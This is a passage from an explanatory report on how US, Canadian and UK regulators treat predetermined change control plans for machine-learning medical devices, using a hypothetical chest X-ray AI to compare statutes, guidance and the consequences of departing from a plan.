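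More recent summaries still give little detail. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examines the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth disclosed complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% of summaries reported race or ethnicity. The researchers considered the demographic reporting better than in the past. This improvement is weak evidence that the 2021 GMLP principles had an effect, because the mix of devices and the FDA's own expectations changed over the same period. The 2024 devices also provide little evidence about the effect of the transparency principles, which came out in the middle of that year.

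*A trustworthy AI reality-check* goes beyond regulators' summaries and scores the documentation of 14 medical AI products, several of them for chest imaging. It awards points for information on intended use, development, ethics, validation and deployment. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but it gave the source of the training data for only five and explained how people had labelled the data for only three. The four products without scientific publications scored lowest.

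An item missing from an FDA summary may still appear in the user manual or in documents the company gives a hospital before a sale. Studies of summaries therefore measure what the public can find, and probably understate what buyers receive. They also cannot show whether radiologists read the information or use the device better because of it.

Some information is missing because nobody did the research. A study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, reported by HealthDay (2026), found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that three of 1,059 radiology devices had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Better labelling would show hospitals that such evidence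 is missing, but the manufacturer would have to run a trial to supply it.

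## How do the principles relate to law and official guidance in each country?

The three regulators wrote the joint principles as advice, using terms such as "can include", "considerations" and "good practice", and expected predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to differ between jurisdictions. Ignoring the principles is therefore not in itself illegal, and following them does not give a company permission to update a device. Whether a company has broken the law or may update a device depends on national law and on the plan a regulator has authorised.

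When the X-ray company retrains its model, it has to consider four kinds of text:

- **Statutes and regulations** bind the company and the regulator. They determine when a changed device needs a new application.
- **An authorised PCCP** covers one device. The company wrote it, but can skip a new application only by keeping to it.
- **Guidance** is the regulator's view of how to meet the law. The company may choose another way that also meets the law.
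- **The joint principles** are more general than guidance and contain no procedure for applying.

Guidance from the FDA and Health Canada is not binding, although people often talk about it as if it were. In its PCCP guidance, the FDA explains that "should" means it recommends something but does not require it. The foreword to Health Canada's *Exemples d'exigences en matière de preuves cliniques pour les instruments médicaux* (2023) describes guidance as an administrative tool without the force of law, and allows other approaches if a company can justify them. However, a company that departs from guidance still has to persuade a reviewer who probably expected it to follow the guidance.

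A recommendation can also gain legal effect by becoming part of an authorised plan. For example, the FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than training data, but the X-ray company can argue for another approach. If the company promises in its PCCP to test every update at three hospitals that supplied no training images, and the FDA authorises the plan, then testing an update at only two would depart from the plan and may require a new marketing submission.

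### United States: the statute

Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 29 December 2022. Under this section, a change that would normally need a new application does not need one if it is consistent with a PCCP that the FDA has approved or cleared. The two verbs refer to different routes to market:

- **Premarket approval** is mainly for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.
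- **A 510(k) submission** leads to clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.

The FDA also accepts PCCPs through a third route, De Novo classification, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. For this route, the FDA relies on a different section of the Act and expects to write specific requirements for the devices.

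Section 515C covers every type of device, not just software, as FDA staff pointed out in the January 2025 webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). They also stressed that PCCPs are optional, and that a manufacturer can always file a new submission for each significant change instead.

Under the statute, the FDA can require a PCCP to include labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes. These conditions can make some of the transparency in the joint principles compulsory. For example, the fourth principle does not legally require the X-ray company to tell hospitals about a fault, but the company would have a legal duty to do so if the FDA made notification a condition of the plan.

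The Act also requires a competitor that uses the X-ray software as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the PCCP. Suppose the authorised version found 92% of collapsed lungs and the first update finds 91%. The competitor must compare its product with the 92% version, so a small loss under one company's plan does not lower the standard for the next company. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

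### United States: the guidance

The FDA published its PCCP guidance as a draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024. According to the FDA's Federal Register notice, the final version clarified the advice on labelling, public summaries, monitoring after release and how to make a change under a plan. It also widened the wording from machine learning to AI, although most of the submissions with PCCPs the agency had reviewed were for machine learning devices. The current edition dates from August 2025, and the FDA's summary of it describes the same three-part plan and three routes to market.

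Each of the five joint principles has a counterpart in the December 2024 edition or in the staff's explanation of it:

| 2023 principle | Counterpart in the FDA's advice |
|---|---|
| Focused and bounded | A "Description of Modifications" with each planned change and its performance specifications |
| Risk based | An "Impact Assessment" of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together |
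| Evidence based | A "Modification Protocol" with test methods and acceptance criteria, using test data independent of the training data |
| Transparent | Labelling and public summaries that describe the plan and the changes made under it |
| Total product lifecycle perspective | Changes made through the manufacturer's quality system, with monitoring after release |

The American advice is more definite about small losses that add up. Staff said in the webinar that the impact assessment should help show that a changed device remains as safe and effective as the version without any of the changes. For the X-ray software, this means comparing every update with the authorised version, not just with the previous version. The manufacturer still has to propose how large a difference is acceptable, and the reviewer has to agree.

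The lifecycle principle has firm legal backing in the United States. Manufacturers must have a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making and correcting their devices. The FDA must refuse premarket approval, including approval of the PCCP, if it finds that the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. It can withhold 510(k) clearance over such a violation only if there is a substantial likelihood that the violation will potentially present a serious risk to health.

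The FDA does not give a complete list of acceptable changes. The team reviewing a device decides whether a proposed change belongs in a plan and what evidence it needs. A company can ask for feedback before it applies, but a favourable reply does not authorise the plan. Asking seems worthwhile when a plan includes unusual changes.

The agency's labelling advice begins before any update. Labelling should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP, that they may have to install updates, and that an update may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. After a change, the manufacturer should add where appropriate:

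- what it changed and how well the device now performs;
- the data it used for training, tuning and testing;
- how it made the change;
- how it will inform users, for instance through revised instructions or a version history.

The FDA also wants the public summary of a device to describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, without revealing trade secrets. Before buying the X-ray software, a hospital could see that the company plans to retrain it for new scanners and what score an update has to reach. This goes further than the 2023 principles, which do not specify that anyone outside the regulator should see the plan.

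### United States: departing from a plan

Before releasing a change, a manufacturer must check that the change is listed in the plan, was made using the plan's methods and meets the plan's specifications. If so, the manufacturer records the change in its quality system and releases it. Otherwise, it must assess the change under the ordinary rules. A listed change that did not follow the plan's methods will probably need a new submission, since plans are meant to contain only changes significant enough to need one without a plan.

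Suppose the X-ray company's protocol specifies the Wilson interval as the formula for the lower bound. An update that finds 360 of 400 collapsed lungs narrowly fails, but the company notices that it would pass under the usual formula and releases it. The company has then departed from its plan, even though retraining was on the list and the software has barely changed.

The FDA considers that departing from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated" and "misbranded". In food and drug law, these terms cover devices sold without the approval or notification that the Act requires, even if nobody has tampered with the software or printed a false label. Section 515C excuses the company from a new submission only while it keeps to its plan, so after a departure it may be selling a device without the necessary authorisation. The Act prohibits shipping such a device between states, and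 the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

This position is rather broad, because some departures must be trivial. The FDA partly allows for that by encouraging manufacturers to discuss a departure with the review team if they think it is not significant. A company can also drop a planned change, or file a new submission for it, without departing from its plan. The X-ray company can therefore stop a failed update without legal penalty.

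Changing the plan itself generally requires a new marketing submission. Staff said in the webinar that a shorter form, the Special 510(k), may be enough when a company is changing its own device's plan and well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. The FDA authorises a plan together with a specific version of the device. If the X-ray company later makes a significant change outside the plan, such as extending the software to children, its new submission must include whatever is needed to establish the PCCP again.

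### Canada

Canada has no equivalent of section 515C. Canadian law sorts devices into four classes by risk, and manufacturers need a licence to sell those in Classes II to IV. Under section 34 of the Government of Canada's *Medical Devices Regulations* (2016), the manufacturer of a Class III or IV device must apply to amend its licence before making a significant change. Health Canada's *Draft guidance on how to interpret ‘significant change’ of a medical device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer may sell the changed device only after receiving the amended licence.

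In the same draft, Health Canada treated changes made according to an authorised PCCP as not significant, so they need no amendment application. Changes to the plan or outside it still follow the ordinary rules. Health Canada finalised the guidance on 31 March 2026. The Canadian exemption depends on how the department interprets its regulations, whereas Congress wrote the American one into a statute. Health Canada can therefore revise its position more easily than Congress can repeal the law, though manufacturers may notice little difference from day to day.

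Some of Health Canada's examples are similar to the X-ray software. Adding a model that detects breathing tubes on chest X-rays is a significant change because it introduces a new risk. So is updating a skin cancer app in a way that alters its sensitivity. Changes made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to return a system to the specification of its latest authorised version, are not significant. The X-ray company could probably rely on the last example if it had to replace a bad update with the authorised software.

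The duty to report significant changes under section 34 applies only to Class III and IV devices, so a PCCP is most useful for those. Health Canada's guidance on machine learning also covers Class II devices, but retraining one may not require a licence amendment.

Health Canada also describes the purpose of PCCPs more narrowly than the FDA. It presents them as a way to authorise planned changes that are "needed to address a known risk", and its example is a model whose performance declines as the data it receives change. The FDA emphasises repeated improvement. Retraining the X-ray software for new scanners should fit both descriptions, since unfamiliar images are a known risk. A plan to retrain twice a year only to raise sensitivity fits the FDA's description more naturally. An applicant to Health Canada might have to explain which risk the more sensitive version reduces, though missed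 collapsed lungs would be an obvious answer.

Health Canada's main advice is in its *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025). This followed a draft of August 2023, and Health Canada's *Guidance documents on medical devices* now gives its date as 1 April 2026. Applicants should disclose that a device uses machine learning, according to the law firm BLG's *Health Canada’s evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025). Fasken (2025), another law firm, reports that their evidence should include a description of how they have considered GMLP and applied it throughout the product's life. In Fasken's view, GMLP had until then been only a tool for improving business practices. The joint text thus became part of the Canadian application process through guidance. It is still not binding, but applicants who have ignored it will find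 it hard to describe how they applied it.

Health Canada (2023) wrote in the draft that transparency is an important aspect of a device's safety and effectiveness and helps people make informed decisions. Disclosure therefore falls within the scope of the review. One reason to tell a hospital about scanners the device hasn't been tested with is then that the device is less safe without the warning.

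Health Canada can also attach binding terms and conditions to a licence. In the 2023 draft, it suggested that these could strengthen the safety of MLMDs already on the market, given the uncertainties of machine learning and PCCPs. Its *Guidance on terms and conditions for class II to IV medical devices*, in force since 1 January 2026, covers how it uses this power under section 36 of the Regulations. In October 2024, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported an example from Marc Lamoureux, who manages Health Canada's digital health work. He said the department was requiring companies to monitor higher-risk devices after sale to check that the data behind them apply to the wider Canadian population. For the X-ray company, this could mean collecting results from Canadian hospitals even if its American plan had no such step.

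Lamoureux also said that Health Canada was already accepting PCCPs, four months before it finalised its machine learning guidance. He credited the FDA with leading on the policy. In 2026 NSF, which advises manufacturers, described the PCCP as a clear regulatory mechanism for managing planned changes to models. It recommended reading Health Canada's new guidance documents together. This makes sense because the application advice, the meaning of "significant change" and the power to impose conditions are in three different texts.

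### United Kingdom

The MHRA helped write the joint principles, but it does not itself assess most devices before sale. Approved bodies, which the MHRA designates and supervises, usually assess devices above the lowest risk class. An approved body would therefore probably review a British company's PCCP, but none of these bodies signed the joint principles.

The main UK law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on European directives. A manufacturer generally has to tell its approved body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or product range. For the highest-risk devices, it also needs approval for design changes that could affect compliance with the basic safety and performance requirements. When the regulators published the 2023 principles, the Regulations had no provision comparable to section 515C. Northern Ireland follows European Union device rules,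 so a company selling throughout the United Kingdom has to consider both sets of rules.

The MHRA has been reforming device regulation in stages, and its programme for software and AI has included work on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). New rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. These rules support the lifecycle principle, since a manufacturer that collects better data on its device should notice a failing update sooner, but they do not give manufacturers advance permission to change a model.

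A PCCP therefore may not have the same effect in Britain as in the United States. A manufacturer can still show one to its approved body at the first assessment and discuss which planned changes the body would consider substantial and whether it accepts the test methods. When an update is ready, the manufacturer submits the results if the rules require another assessment. The early discussion saves some argument over methods, but the manufacturer must still wait for any required assessment. Companies with a new regulatory problem can also look to the AI Airlock, a programme the MHRA launched in 2024 to work through such problems with selected manufacturers, though taking part does not authorise a device.

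### Can one plan serve all three countries?

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Section 34 of the Medical Devices Regulations, as Health Canada interprets "significant change" | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, with no express provision for PCCPs when the 2023 principles appeared |
| **Guidance** | PCCP guidance, August 2025 edition | Machine learning guidance (April 2026) and significant change guidance (March 2026) | The joint principles, plus advice from the approved body |
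| **Authorisation of PCCPs today** | Yes | Yes | Do not assume so; ask the approved body |
| **Effect of a departure** | Usually a new submission; selling without one can make the device adulterated and misbranded | The change loses its exemption and, if significant, needs an amended licence | The ordinary rules on changes apply |

A company can use one technical plan in all three countries but needs a separate decision in each. The description of changes, the protocol and the impact assessment can stay largely the same. The company would add US labelling, an explanation for Health Canada of the risk each change addresses, and whatever the British approved body asks for. If one reviewer asks for a stricter threshold, adopting that threshold in all three countries is simplest.

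The IMDRF guidance of August 2026 should help with software. It does not help with other products, as the insurer Medmarc noted in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Section 515C, by contrast, applies to any device.

Even under identical plans, an update can pass in one country and fail in another if the countries authorise different versions. Suppose the X-ray company's plan allows sensitivity to fall by a total of one percentage point from the authorised version. The FDA authorises the original software, which has a sensitivity of 92.0%. The company releases its first update in the United States, at 91.0%, and then applies in Canada with that version. The second update, at 90.0%, passes in Canada because it is one point below the version authorised there, but fails in the United States because it is two points below the original. The company has to maintain two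 versions or hold the update back in both countries. It could have avoided this by naming the same reference version in every plan, or by using the fixed floor of 87%, which the second update meets in both countries.
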